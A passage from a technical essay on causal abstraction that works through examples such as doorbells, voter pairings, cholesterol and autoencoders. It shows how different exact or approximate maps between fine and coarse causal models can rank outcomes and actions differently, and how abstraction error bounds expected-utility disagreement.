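If U = Y, holding the bell still while current flows gives an outcome worth 0 under the first map and 1 under the second. Ringing the bell by hand with no current reverses these values. The first map ignores the button's value, so under the stricter 2018 rule, setting the button counts as doing nothing, although it changes the current. The first map therefore satisfies that rule only if we exclude interventions that set the button without also setting the current, while the second map satisfies it without this exclusion.

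*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) defines a coarsening of a causal graph without cycles as a division of its variables into groups such that the arrows between groups also form no cycle. Four of the five ways to divide the doorbell's three variables meet this definition. The fifth groups the button with the bell and fails because arrows would run from that group to the current and back.

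The paper cites a theorem that these coarsenings form a lattice, so any two of them have a common refinement (the coarsest valid grouping that divides the variables at least as finely as both) and a common coarsening (the finest valid grouping that both can be merged into). For our two doorbell groupings, the common refinement keeps all three variables separate, and the common coarsening puts them all in one group. Two people who used "the effect" for different things could state their disagreement in the common refinement, because it separates the current from the bell. In the common coarsening, the effect is no longer a separate variable.

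The finest valid common coarsening of two groupings can merge a variable that neither grouping merged. Suppose a causes d, d causes c, and b is unconnected to the others. Grouping a with b is valid, and so is grouping b with c. Combining the two groupings puts a, b and c together, but this group would both cause d and be caused by it, so the finest valid common coarsening has to include d in the group as well.

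These results concern only the causal graph, so they do not show which groupings produce the same coarse equations. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* gives conditions under which a related kind of grouping is unique. In its models, some observed variables influence hidden factors, which in turn influence other observed variables. We can split a factor into two without changing anything observable. For example, if two variables influence a factor that influences two others, we could give each of those two others its own factor with the same inputs.

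The paper rules out such splits by assuming that each factor has at least one observed variable that influences no other factor, and at least one that no other factor influences. This makes the connections between variables and factors unique, apart from the order of the factors. The assumption is weaker than requiring a constructive abstraction, because the groups may still overlap elsewhere.

Learning the factors is harder than proving that they are unique. In 13 sets of synthetic experiments built to satisfy the assumption, with at least some of the mechanisms linear, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

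### Mixing variables together

So far the groups of fine variables have not overlapped, but exactness alone does not require this. Let the fine variables X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, let the coarse variables Z₁ and Z₂ be the same, and suppose people may only do nothing or set both coins at once. The obvious map sets Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = X₂. Another map sets Z₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Z₂ = X₂, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they are equal.

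The second map is also exact. If neither coin is set, X₁ ⊕ X₂ is a fair coin independent of X₂. Setting the coins to (a, b) corresponds to setting the coarse variables to (a ⊕ b, b). With the utility U = Z₁, the state (1,1) is worth 1 under the first map and 0 under the second, and the values are reversed for (0,1). The second map fails if we also allow interventions on X₁ alone, because setting X₁ to 0 makes Z₁ equal to Z₂ while both remain random, and no coarse intervention does that.

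Zaghw and colleagues use the same XOR operation to change the fine model's variables to Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. The original map, Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = X₂, becomes Z₁ = Y₁ ⊕ Y₂ and Z₂ = Y₂. The map stays exact, as it does under any one-to-one relabelling of the fine model. But it is no longer constructive, because Y₂ now affects both coarse variables.

The change of variables also affects which interventions are hard. Setting X₁ to 0 is no longer a hard intervention, as the previous section noted. Neither is setting X₂ to 0, which now means replacing Y₁ with Y₁ ⊕ Y₂ and setting Y₂ to 0. Only interventions that set both original variables remain hard. Whether a map is constructive therefore depends on which variables we use to describe the fine model. A later section discusses this dependence when considering constructiveness as a rule for choosing maps.

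Englberger and Dhami describe a continuous version that is closer to how neural networks may store information. Suppose a network represents two concepts as perpendicular directions in a plane, and these directions do not line up with its two neurons. Changing one concept without the other then requires changing both neurons. If the plane holds three concepts, their directions can't all be perpendicular, and the concepts can't all vary independently.

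They present these cases as strong abstractions that are not constructive, which would make them counterexamples to the conjecture of Beckers and Halpern. The cases are counterexamples only if moving along a concept's direction counts as an available intervention. Under the original definition, interventions set individual neurons to constants. Setting one neuron restricts both concepts together, and setting both neurons fixes both concepts. No such intervention fixes one concept and leaves the other free, so these abstractions aren't strong by that definition.

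### Which changes of variables keep every constructive map

Learning a representation often doesn't fully determine its variables. For example, a training method may recover which variables belong together in a block, but not the order of the blocks or the coordinates inside each one. Zaghw and colleagues ask whether constructive maps still hold despite this ambiguity. They assume that the fine model is deterministic, that its variables fall into fixed blocks with one coarse concept for each, and that interventions act only on whole blocks.

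By their theorem, a one-to-one change T of the fine states preserves every constructive map built on the given blocks exactly when T is a one-to-one change within each block followed by a reordering of the variables. The reordering may scatter the members of a block, but it may only move a variable to a position with the same possible values. Each concept then depends on the variables of its old block in their new positions.

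To prove one direction, suppose T has this form. We can then undo the reordering and the change within each block and apply the old map, and each concept still depends on one group of variables. For the other direction, Zaghw and colleagues consider the map that keeps the complete value of every block. If this map is still constructive after T is applied, each original block must be recoverable from its own new group of variables, so T can't have mixed the blocks.

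The theorem assumes that we update the correspondence between blocks and concepts along with the representation. Suppose a new representation swaps the first and second blocks. The updated map takes the first concept from the second block and gives every state the same utility as before. If we keep the old correspondence, a utility defined on the first concept now depends on the second. If the two concepts have interchangeable roles in the coarse model, the outdated map can still be exact, and then testing for exactness wouldn't reveal the mistake.

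The theorem is also about preserving every constructive map, and a change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular one. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in the blocks {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}. The coarse variables are X₁ ⊕ X₂ and X₃ ⊕ X₄. The change adds X₃ to both members of the first block:

T₊(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (x₁ ⊕ x₃, x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃, x₄).

The first coarse variable is unaffected, because x₃ cancels in (x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁ ⊕ x₂. The second block doesn't change. So this map remains constructive even though T₊ mixes the blocks. A map that kept x₁ and x₂ separate would not remain constructive, because recovering either of them would require x₃.

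### Moving interventions between learned representations

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small experiment on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. For each observation, they drew four numbers between −1 and 1 independently, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂, and combined them into ten numbers. Each autoencoder compressed an observation into two blocks of two numbers. The coarse model included s₁ and s₂ as concepts and omitted u₁ and u₂ as details.

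The researchers trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, and kept only those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01. On this scale, a perfect reconstruction scores 0 and always guessing the average scores 1. The reference passed, as did four of the ten, with errors just under 0.008. The other six had errors of about 0.10.

The researchers used examples labelled with the true values of s₁ and s₂ to find out which block of the reference model held which concept. Each block predicted one concept almost perfectly and was no use for predicting the other. They then matched the reference model's blocks to those of the other autoencoders, without using concept labels, by comparing how the models encoded the same observations.

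Next they tested interventions such as "set s₁ to 0.3 and change nothing else". Many values of a block have the same s₁, so the coarse intervention doesn't specify a single edit. They chose the edit that changed the block's value least, transferred it to the other autoencoders and compared each decoded result with the correct observation. Over 5,000 interventions on each concept, the error was about 0.007 in the reference model and at most 0.012 in the four others.

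The transfer worked, but under favourable conditions. The autoencoders' structure matched the process that generated the data, and Zaghw and colleagues describe the result as an approximate illustration that does not establish an exact abstraction. The labels were also needed to pick out s₁ and s₂, because the causal structure alone could not. In the process that generated the data, s₁ and u₁ have the same distribution and play interchangeable roles, as do s₂ and u₂. An ideal map from the two blocks to u₁ and u₂ would therefore be as exact and constructive as one to s₁ and s₂. If someone wanted the first concept to be high, the labelled examples determined that this preference was about s₁ rather than u₁.

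## When two valid maps rank outcomes or interventions differently

A second exact map causes no problem for a utility if it leaves every ranking unchanged. On the control panel with a lever and a signal, swapping the labels 0 and 1 reverses the ranking of red and green signals if U = Y. But suppose someone only wants the signal to match the lever, so U is 1 when X = Y and 0 otherwise. Matching pairs still match after the swap, so both maps give every fine state the same utility, and we can use either one.

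### A test for rankings of outcomes

Let τ be a surjective exact map to a coarse model with finitely many states, and let σ be the permutation of those states induced by an automorphism of the model. If U is a utility function on the coarse states, the maps τ and σ∘τ give the fine states the utilities U∘τ and U∘σ∘τ. These rank the fine states identically exactly when U∘σ = U.

If U∘σ = U, the two utilities are the same function, so their rankings agree. Conversely, suppose the rankings agree. Then one utility is a strictly increasing function g of the other. Since τ reaches every coarse state, U(σ(y)) = g(U(y)) for every coarse state y. But σ only permutes the states, so U∘σ takes the same values as U, and g is a strictly increasing function from a finite set of numbers onto itself. It must send the smallest number to the smallest, the next smallest to the next smallest, and so on, so g is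 the identity and U∘σ = U.

The proof rules out a relabelled map that gives different numbers in the same order when there are finitely many coarse states, but this can happen when there are infinitely many. Suppose the coarse model is a counter that can show any integer, and the validity test ignores probabilities. Then adding 1 to every reading is an automorphism. It turns U(y) = y into y + 1, which ranks everything as before. A swap can't change the numbers and keep their order, even in an infinite model, because doing it twice restores every state, whereas an increasing function that moves a number up moves it further up the second time.

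When a utility fails the test, the two maps always rank some pair of states in opposite orders, rather than differing only over ties. To find such a pair, take the highest value v that U and U∘σ assign to different sets of coarse states. The two sets are the same size because σ is a permutation, so each contains a state that the other lacks. Let y be a state to which only U assigns v, and y′ a state to which only U∘σ assigns v. The two utilities agree about everything above v, so (U∘σ)(y) < v and U(y′) < v. U therefore ranks y above y′, and U∘σ does the reverse.

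In the example with four voters in two pairs, exchanging the totals G₁ and G₂ is an automorphism of the coarse model. It leaves both −|G₁ − G₂| and the total number of yes votes unchanged, so both pass as utilities. The utility G₁ − G₂ fails because the exchange changes its sign, which reverses every strict preference. The utility G₁ also fails, but the exchange reverses only some preferences. The nine possible combinations of totals form 36 pairs. The exchange reverses the order of nine pairs, such as (2,1) and (1,2), and preserves the order of nine others, such as (2,2) and (0,0). The remaining 18 are tied under one map but not the other.

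A utility passes if it gives the same value to any two states that the symmetry exchanges. The symmetry leaves the three combinations with equal totals unchanged and exchanges the other six in pairs, so a passing utility is defined by six numbers instead of nine. On the panel, it is defined by two numbers instead of four, and the only preference it can represent is for or against a match between lever and signal.

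A utility that passes this test can still give different rankings when the variables are grouped differently. For example, −|G₁ − G₂| doesn't change when the two totals are swapped, but the pairings 12|34 and 13|24 rank the votes (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) in opposite orders. When no coarse symmetry relates two maps τ₁ and τ₂, we have to compare the pulled-back utilities U∘τ₁ and U∘τ₂ directly. The argument about g still applies, because any two surjective maps to the same finite coarse model give utilities with the same set of values. The rankings therefore agree if and only if U∘τ₁ and U∘τ₂ are equal at every fine state.

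The argument for a strict reversal must use probabilities here instead of numbers of states, because the two maps may send different numbers of fine states to each coarse state. If both exact maps send doing nothing at the fine level to doing nothing at the coarse level, each value of U has the same probability under both. So if the two utilities differ at any fine state that can occur without intervention, they rank some pair of such states in opposite orders.

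### How the maps can still agree about actions

Most decisions are about actions, whose outcomes are uncertain. For these, exactness gives

expected U∘τ under i = expected U under ω(i).

The right-hand side contains ω but not τ. So if two exact maps have the same ω, they give every allowed intervention the same expected utility, even if they assign different utilities to individual outcomes. If they have the same τ, they have the same pulled-back utility, so they rank both outcomes and interventions the same way. Two exact maps can therefore rank allowed interventions differently only if they differ in both τ and ω.

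This holds for more than averages, because two exact maps with the same ω give each action the same distribution over coarse states. A cautious person who judges actions only by their worst result, or by the chance of falling below some level, would also reach the same verdict with either map.

The voters show how large the gap between outcomes and actions can be. Each votes yes independently with probability p, and people may only run or withhold advertisements, which count as the same coarse interventions under every pairing. Write q for 1 − p. The totals differ by two with probability 2p²q², and they differ by one when there are one or three yes votes, which has probability 4pq(p² + q²). So

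expected −|G₁ − G₂| = −[4p²q² + 4pq(p² + q²)] = −4pq(1 − pq).

Under all three pairings, an advertisement with p = 0.5 has an expected utility of −0.75 and one with p = 0.9 has −0.3276, so everyone who holds this utility would run the second advertisement. With U = G₁ − G₂, swapping the totals reverses every strict preference between outcomes, but every advertisement has an expected utility of 0 under both maps.

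Exactness also guarantees that the best allowed fine action translates to the best allowed coarse one, provided that the fine utility is the coarse utility pulled back through the map. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) drop this condition in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. The researchers link a fine bandit to a coarse one by an exact map, but each bandit has its own reward variable with its own values. They prove that the best fine action doesn't always translate to the best coarse one.

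One of their counterexamples is a label swap like the one on the panel. If a treatment and its reward are both binary and the mechanism is symmetric, we can swap the labels of both, which translates the best treatment to the worst. Zennaro and colleagues think such symmetry may be unlikely in practice, and note that requiring the reward map to preserve order would rule out the swap.

Their other counterexample still works under that requirement. In a version with simple numbers, a safe action always gives a fine reward of 0.5, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The safe action is better on average, 0.5 against 0.4. Now suppose the map sends fine rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to coarse rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1. The safe action then averages only 0.1, while the gamble still averages 0.4. Rescaling rewards unevenly keeps the order of the outcomes but can change which action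 has the higher average. When the map is exact, the average reward of an action differs from that of its translation by at most the reward discrepancy, Zennaro and colleagues' measure of how far the map moves the reward distribution.

If two utilities pulled back along surjective maps rank all outcomes alike, then by the earlier test they are the same function, so they also rank all gambles alike.

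### Actions that the maps translate differently

The two maps no longer agree about the voters if someone can decide how particular people vote. Suppose p = 0.5 and we make voters 1 and 2 vote yes. Under 12|34, G₁ is 2 and G₂ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the expected utility of −|G₁ − G₂| is −1. Under 13|24, each pair has one certain yes vote and one undecided voter. Half the time the totals differ by one, and otherwise they are equal, so the expected utility is −0.5. Without the intervention, it is −0.75 under both maps, so intervening lowers expected utility under 12|34 and raises it under 13|24.

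Fixing one voter isn't enough to cause a conflict. If only voter 1 must vote yes, the other three remain interchangeable, and the expected utility is −0.75 under every pairing.

The conflict doesn't contradict the result about ω, because only the map for 12|34 is exact for this intervention. We could make the map for 13|24 exact too by allowing soft coarse interventions. That map would then translate the action as replacing the rule for each total with "one plus a fair coin flip". Both maps would satisfy the exactness equation but translate the action differently, as a conflict requires.

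In the house with a kitchen lamp and a hall lamp, the two maps conflict even though both are exact for every hard intervention. Utility U is 1 if "the lamp" is lit and 0 otherwise. The table gives expected utilities, assuming each switch is on half the time unless someone sets it.

| Intervention | Kitchen map | Hall map |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn on the kitchen switch | 1 | 0.5 |
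| Turn the hall switch to high | 0.5 | 1 |
| Turn on the kitchen switch, turn off the hall switch | 1 | 0 |
| Turn on both switches | 1 | 1 |

Someone who could operate only one switch would choose the kitchen switch under one map and the hall switch under the other. The maps differ in ω as well as τ, because turning on the kitchen switch counts as setting the coarse switch under the kitchen map but as doing nothing under the hall map.

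Two valid maps can rank both outcomes and interventions differently without ranking any two actions in opposite orders. In the doorbell example, U = Y, and Y is either the bell or the current. Suppose people may do nothing or set one of the three variables. Ringing the bell by hand is worth 1 if Y is the bell, but only 0.5, the same as doing nothing, if Y is the current. Setting the button or the current has the same value under both maps. Some actions are therefore tied under one map but not the other, but no two are ranked in opposite orders. That changes if people can set two variables together. Stopping the current while ringing the bell by hand is better than doing nothing if Y is the bell, and worse if Y is the current.

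A conflict over actions depends on ω, so it matters how people decide which coarse intervention an action counts as. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that causal modellers often leave this step implicit. In their example dialogue, Omar doesn't know whether A causes B or B causes A, while Sofia is sure that A causes B. She proposes setting B to 5 as a test and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar's first attempt doesn't fix B at 5. His second does, but A changes too, and Sofia replies that he also intervened on A. She accepts the experiment only once the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people classify actions in this way, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data.

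A similar problem arises with abstraction maps if each person chooses an ω to suit their own τ, because several maps can then be exact and still support opposite actions. The swapped panel map, for example, is exact only because ω may count moving the lever to the left as setting X to 1. If everyone agrees on ω before testing the maps, any that are exact will give the same expected utility for every allowed action.

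### Two intervention maps for one state map

Sometimes τ is fixed and only ω is ambiguous. In the parity example by Massidda and colleagues, replacing the third integer with the sum of the first two could count as either of two coarse rules. One makes the third integer even when the first two have the same parity, and the other makes it even when the first two are both even.

This ambiguity doesn't change the value of anything in the fine model, because U∘τ doesn't depend on ω. If U is 1 when the third integer is even, every triple of integers has the same utility under either translation. The coarse model also gives the same expected utility under both, because the two rules differ only when the first two integers are both odd, and no background condition produces that case. More generally, if ω and ω′ are both exact with the same τ, the coarse distributions under ω(i) and ω′(i) are equal,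 because both equal τ(P_L under i). Two exact maps can therefore conflict over an action only if they translate it into coarse interventions that lead to different distributions.

The choice of ω could still mislead someone who planned with the coarse model alone and combined interventions. Suppose they first make both integers odd, say 1 and 1, and then replace the third with the sum. The sum, 2, is even and so worth 1. The same-parity rule predicts this correctly, while the both-even rule predicts an odd number, worth 0. Massidda and colleagues use this setting to show how their stricter definition rejects the both-even rule. Correcting this mistaken prediction doesn't require anyone to reconsider what they value.

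### Coarse actions that people can carry out in several ways

The reverse problem is more serious, and arises when several fine interventions count as the same coarse intervention but have different effects. An exact map can't have this problem, because if i and i′ both translate to j, they must both produce the coarse distribution under j. But many everyday quantities are sums or averages, for which exactness often fails.

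Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), give an invented example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. The risk of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. With their figures for how common each type is, the risk in the untouched population is about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk, depending on how the doctor does it.

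There is only one τ here, and the utility of each fine state is clear. Someone who wants to avoid heart disease can say which of two drugs is better if they know what each does to HDL and LDL. But they can't compare "set total cholesterol to medium" with "do nothing", because the first has no single value.

Spirtes and Scheines consider reporting the whole range of possible effects, averaging over the possibilities using prior probabilities, or answering "can't tell". They warn against reporting one of the possible numbers as if it were the only one. A randomised trial would lead to this mistake, because nothing in its results would show that they depended on the particular drug used.

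The ambiguity matters only for some utilities. In a second version of their example, medium total cholesterol gives a 0.3 risk of heart disease, whichever type is high. A utility that depends only on heart disease now gives the coarse action a definite value. But in their model HDL also affects the risk of another illness, which is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the utility includes this illness, the action's value still depends on how the doctor carries it out.

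One solution is therefore to merge only fine states with the same effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds coarse variables from such "causal classes", so a person can set the coarse variable by choosing any fine state in the class. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) describes a method that, with suitable settings, learns the same classes. In the original cholesterol example, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have four different risks, so none can be merged and total cholesterol isn't a valid coarse variable. In the second version, the classes for heart disease are exactly the three levels of total cholesterol. But the classes depend on the chosen effect, and these would be too coarse for someone who also cared about the other illness.

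Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, doubt that one can usually avoid the problem. In their simplest example, each X causes the corresponding Y, with Y₁ = α₁X₁ and Y₂ = α₂X₂, and the coarse variables are the totals X₁ + X₂ and Y₁ + Y₂. With α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 1, raising the X total by 10 raises the Y total by 30 if the whole increase goes to X₁, and by 10 if it goes to X₂. If X₁ falls by 10 and X₂ rises by 20, the X total still rises by 10, but the Y total falls by 10.

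The coarse action has a definite effect only if α₁ and α₂ are equal. Beckers and Halpern generalize this condition to averages of many variables, where a unit increase in any cause must have the same effect on the sum of the outcomes. Zhu and colleagues regard unequal effects as the normal case. The direction of causation can also be unclear. In a model from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ influences Y₁ but Y₂ influences X₂. Raising the average of the X's affects the average of the Y's only if X₁ changes, and changing the Y's can also affect the X's.

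Zhu and colleagues therefore define a coarse action to include how it is implemented. Each value of the coarse variable comes with a probability distribution over the fine states that have that value. One option is the "natural" distribution, which uses the proportions that occur without intervention. In the cholesterol example, about 73% of people with medium cholesterol have high LDL. Setting cholesterol to medium in the natural proportions gives a risk of 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.61. That is worse than doing nothing, although a drug that raised only HDL would be much better.

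*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) also treats a coarse intervention as a distribution over fine ones. In its example, an analyst sorts three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". One cheap plan leads to an approved claim with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and the expensive plan with probability 0.9. If a customer values an approved claim at 1 and the lower price at 0.2, the good cheap plan is worth 1.1, the expensive plan 0.9 and the bad cheap plan 0.3. "Buy a cheap plan" can therefore be better or worse than "buy the expensive plan", depending on the distribution over the two cheap plans.

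Weighting the cheap plans by how often companies offer them gives a cheap plan a single value, but that value depends on the company. At one company, a cheap plan is the good one 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.94. At the other, a cheap plan is the good one only 20% of the time, so it is worth 0.46. The recommended choice changes from cheap to expensive, although the utility and τ stay the same.

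Using natural proportions is also easy to confuse with observing the total. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, stress that setting a total differs from waiting until it happens to reach some value. Suppose the parts have no effect on an outcome, but a hidden factor influences both. The outcome will then differ between people with high and low totals, and anyone who treated this difference as the effect of an action would wrongly expect changing the total to change the outcome. Tsao and colleagues therefore require an intervention on a total to cut each of its parts off from its usual causes.

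Tsao and colleagues apply this to instrumental variables, a common way to estimate effects without an experiment. An instrument changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through that change. Researchers estimating the effect of schooling on wages have assumed that the time of year someone was born meets these conditions. Suppose an extra year of schooling raises wages by 3 units if it is of one kind and by 1 if it is of another. If the instrument affects only the second kind, the estimated effect of "a year of schooling" is 1. A government that valued wages and had an alternative worth 2 would reject more schooling on this evidence, even if it had planned to fund the first kind, which would raise them by 3. The estimate is correct only for policies that match the instrument, or when all kinds of schooling have the same effect per year. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*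 (2025) finds that related problems arise even without hidden factors, because people who get more of a combined treatment may also get a different kind of treatment from those who get less.

### Detailed observations can bring a conflict back

When two exact maps give an action the same expected utility, their disagreements about individual outcomes cancel out on average. Someone who learns part of the outcome may find that they no longer cancel. Suppose the four voters each vote yes with probability 0.5, and we find out how voters 1 and 2 voted. The expected utility of −|G₁ − G₂| is now:

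| Votes of voters 1 and 2 | Probability | Pairs 12 and 34 | Pairs 13 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Different | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Average before finding out | | −0.75 | −0.75 |

This disagreement can reverse a choice. Suppose two separate groups of four have voted on the same question, and an official must adopt one group's result. Members of group A vote yes with probability 0.5. Members of group B, who have seen a hostile advertisement, vote yes with probability 0.1. Before any votes are known, A is worth −0.75 and B is worth −0.3276 under every pairing, so the official should adopt B's result.

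The official then learns that voters 1 and 2 voted yes in both groups. Under 12|34, the first pair's total is 2 in each group. The second pair's total will probably be well below 2 in B, so A is worth −1 and B −1.8. Under 13|24, each pair already has one yes vote, and the remaining two voters are more likely to agree in B than in A, so A is worth −0.5 and B −0.18. The official should switch to A under the first pairing and stay with B under the second.

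The pairings still agree if the official learns only how many people voted yes. For example, when two of the four voted yes, the six possible combinations of votes are equally likely, and each pairing assigns −2 to two of them and 0 to the other four, for an average of −2/3. The number of yes votes is G₁ + G₂ under every pairing, so the coarse model alone determines the expected value given that number. The same is true of any observation that is the same function of the coarse state under both maps, as long as the maps have the same ω.

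An official who sees all four votes is comparing outcomes again, so the maps disagree wherever their pulled-back utilities differ. A list of allowed interventions that contains only fixed actions can therefore hide this disagreement. Each fixed action may have the same expected utility under every map, while a rule such as "adopt B unless voters 1 and 2 both voted yes" has different expected utilities under different maps. The rule depends on individual votes, which the coarse model doesn't contain.

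## Maps that are only approximately valid

Few coarse models match a real system exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give an example from climate science in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. The fine model records wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid in the equatorial Pacific. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and El Niño is a state of the temperature variable. Researchers had learned this coarse model from data, and its predictions were informative but only roughly right. The map between the two models fails the exactness condition. To keep such maps, we have to measure how far they are from exact.

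### Measuring the error

The exactness condition compares two distributions for each allowed intervention i. The error for that intervention is the distance between them:

D(τ(P_L under i), P_H under ω(i)).

The abstraction error of the map combines these distances over all allowed interventions, usually by taking the maximum or a weighted average.

One common distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the room with two bulbs, removing either bulb alone gives an error of 1/4, because the chance that some bulb works is then 1/2 while the coarse model still predicts 3/4. Removing neither bulb or both gives an error of 0. If all four actions are allowed, the maximum error is 1/4 and the unweighted average is 1/8.

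Beckers and colleagues start from a distance between coarse states instead. In a deterministic model, they take the largest distance between the state that τ produces and the state that the coarse model predicts, over all contexts and allowed interventions. If the contexts have probabilities, they average over contexts but still take the worst intervention. They also offer a version that measures the probability of a discrepancy of at least β, for people who care only about serious errors. All these versions match fine contexts to coarse ones to minimize the error.

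They also propose averaging over the ways of carrying out a coarse action. Someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do that, so that method should get little weight.

More recent definitions leave similar choices open. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) allows any distance or divergence, takes the maximum over sets of coarse variables, and keeps separate errors for observations and interventions.

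### How the choice of measure can change which map is better

In a variant of the smoking example by Zennaro and colleagues, the fine model gives a non-smoker a 0.12 chance of cancer and the coarse model gives 0.20. By comparison, a second map's coarse model assigns zero probability to an event that happens 2% of the time.

| Fine probability | Coarse probability | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
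|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.084 | infinite |

The second map is better by total variation and worse by the other two measures, which penalise mistakes about rare events more heavily.

The weights on interventions matter too. In the earlier example of the house with a kitchen lamp and a hall lamp, suppose that both lamps are now unreliable. The kitchen lamp fails to light 4% of the time when its switch is on. The hall lamp fails 20% of the time on the low setting and never on high. In the coarse model, the lamp always follows the switch. If every allowed intervention sets both switches, the kitchen map has an error of 0.04 whenever the kitchen switch is on, and the hall map has an error of 0.2 whenever the hall switch is on low.

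The kitchen map has the smaller maximum error. If half of the interventions turn the kitchen switch on, its average error is 0.02. The hall map's average error is about 0.067 if the three hall settings are equally common, but 0.01 if people use the low setting 5% of the time. So if someone values "the lamp is lit" and adopts the map with the smaller average error, how often people use the low setting determines which lamp that person values.

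The input distribution can also change which map has the lower error when nobody intervenes. Suppose two households each have the hall switch on, at low or high, half the time. The first has it on low 25% of the time, which gives the hall map an error of 0.05. The second has it on low 5% of the time, which gives an error of 0.01. The kitchen map has an error of 0.02 in both, so it is more accurate than the hall map in the first household and less accurate in the second.

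Some measures add other terms to the error. When an algorithm also learns the coarse model, it can reach zero error by merging everything into a single state. Zennaro and colleagues therefore propose minimising the error plus λ times the information loss, where the modeller chooses λ. In their smoking example, the map that keeps the labels scores 0.44λ and the swapped map scores 0.22 + 0.31λ, so the swapped map has the lower score if λ is above about 1.7.

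### A bound on expected utility

A small error does guarantee something about actions. Suppose the total variation error is at most ε for every allowed intervention, and let R be the range of U, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. Then

|expected U∘τ under i − expected U under ω(i)| ≤ εR.

Some coarse states have more probability in the first distribution than in the second, and others have less. The total excess equals the total shortfall, and both equal the total variation, which is at most ε. We can therefore turn one distribution into the other by moving at most ε of probability between states. This changes the expected utility by at most εR, which happens when ε of probability moves from the worst state to the best.

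If two maps have errors ε₁ and ε₂ and the same intervention map ω, both expected utilities are close to the same coarse prediction, so they differ by at most (ε₁ + ε₂)R. For example, with errors of 0.02 and 0.05 and a utility between 0 and 1, the values the two maps give to any allowed action differ by at most 0.07. When both errors are 0, this is the earlier result that exact maps with the same ω give every allowed action the same value.

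The bound also implies that if one action is better than another by more than 2εR in the coarse model, the pulled-back utility ranks them the same way. Someone who picks the action that looks best in the coarse model loses at most 2εR compared with the best allowed action.

These guarantees need the maximum error. If a map has an average error of 0.01 and one action has a weight of 2% in that average, the error for that action could be as high as 0.5. If the coarse model overrates the action, a person looking for the best option is likely to pick it. The average error is suitable for someone who takes actions in roughly the proportions used for the weights, but it can badly mislead someone who uses the model to search for unusual actions.

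For other distances, the bound needs a conversion. If the Jensen–Shannon distance, computed with natural logarithms, is d, then the total variation is at most √2·d, so an error of 0.077 could change expected utility by up to 11% of its range. For the average distance between states that Beckers and colleagues use, an error of α changes expected utility by at most Kα if U changes by at most K per unit of distance.

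### Single outcomes and rare disasters

The bound applies to averages, so it doesn't limit disagreement about individual outcomes. The three pairings of four voters all have an error of 0 for every advertising campaign, but they disagree about the value of the vote (1,1,0,0) by the full range of the utility.

The bound is also weak when a utility has rare extreme values. Suppose a dam's operators value a year's output of electricity at between 0 and 10, and the collapse of the dam at −1,000,000. With an error of 0.001, the bound allows expected utility to be wrong by about 1,000, which is a hundred times the largest possible difference in the value of the output. The bound falls below 10 only when the error is under about 1 in 100,000.

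The actual mistake may be much smaller than the bound. If the map wrongly shifts 0.001 of probability from one ordinary level of output to another, the expected utility is wrong by at most 0.01. If it misses a 0.001 chance of collapse, the expected utility is wrong by about 1,000. Total variation is the same for both mistakes because it does not depend on U. The operators could get a more useful answer by measuring the error in the probability of collapse separately.

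### A small error and a complete reversal

We can infer little about values from a small error, as the control panel with a lever and a signal shows. We saw that swapping the labels 0 and 1 gives a second exact map when the lever is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose instead that the lever is on the right (X = 1) with probability 0.5 + δ in both the fine and the coarse model, and that the signal still copies the lever.

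The original map is exact. With no intervention, the swapped map gives X = 1 a probability of 0.5 − δ and the coarse model gives it 0.5 + δ, so the swapped map's error is 2δ. The error is the same if someone sets only the signal, because the lever stays random, and it is zero if someone sets the lever. The maximum error is therefore 2δ, which is 0.02 if the lever is on the right 51% of the time.

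With U = Y, the two pulled-back utilities still rank red and green in opposite orders, and at every fine state they differ by 1, the whole range of U. This is true however small δ is, so tightening the tolerance doesn't gradually bring the remaining utilities closer together. A tolerance of 0.02 allows both the utility and its exact reverse, but a tolerance of 0.019 allows only the first.

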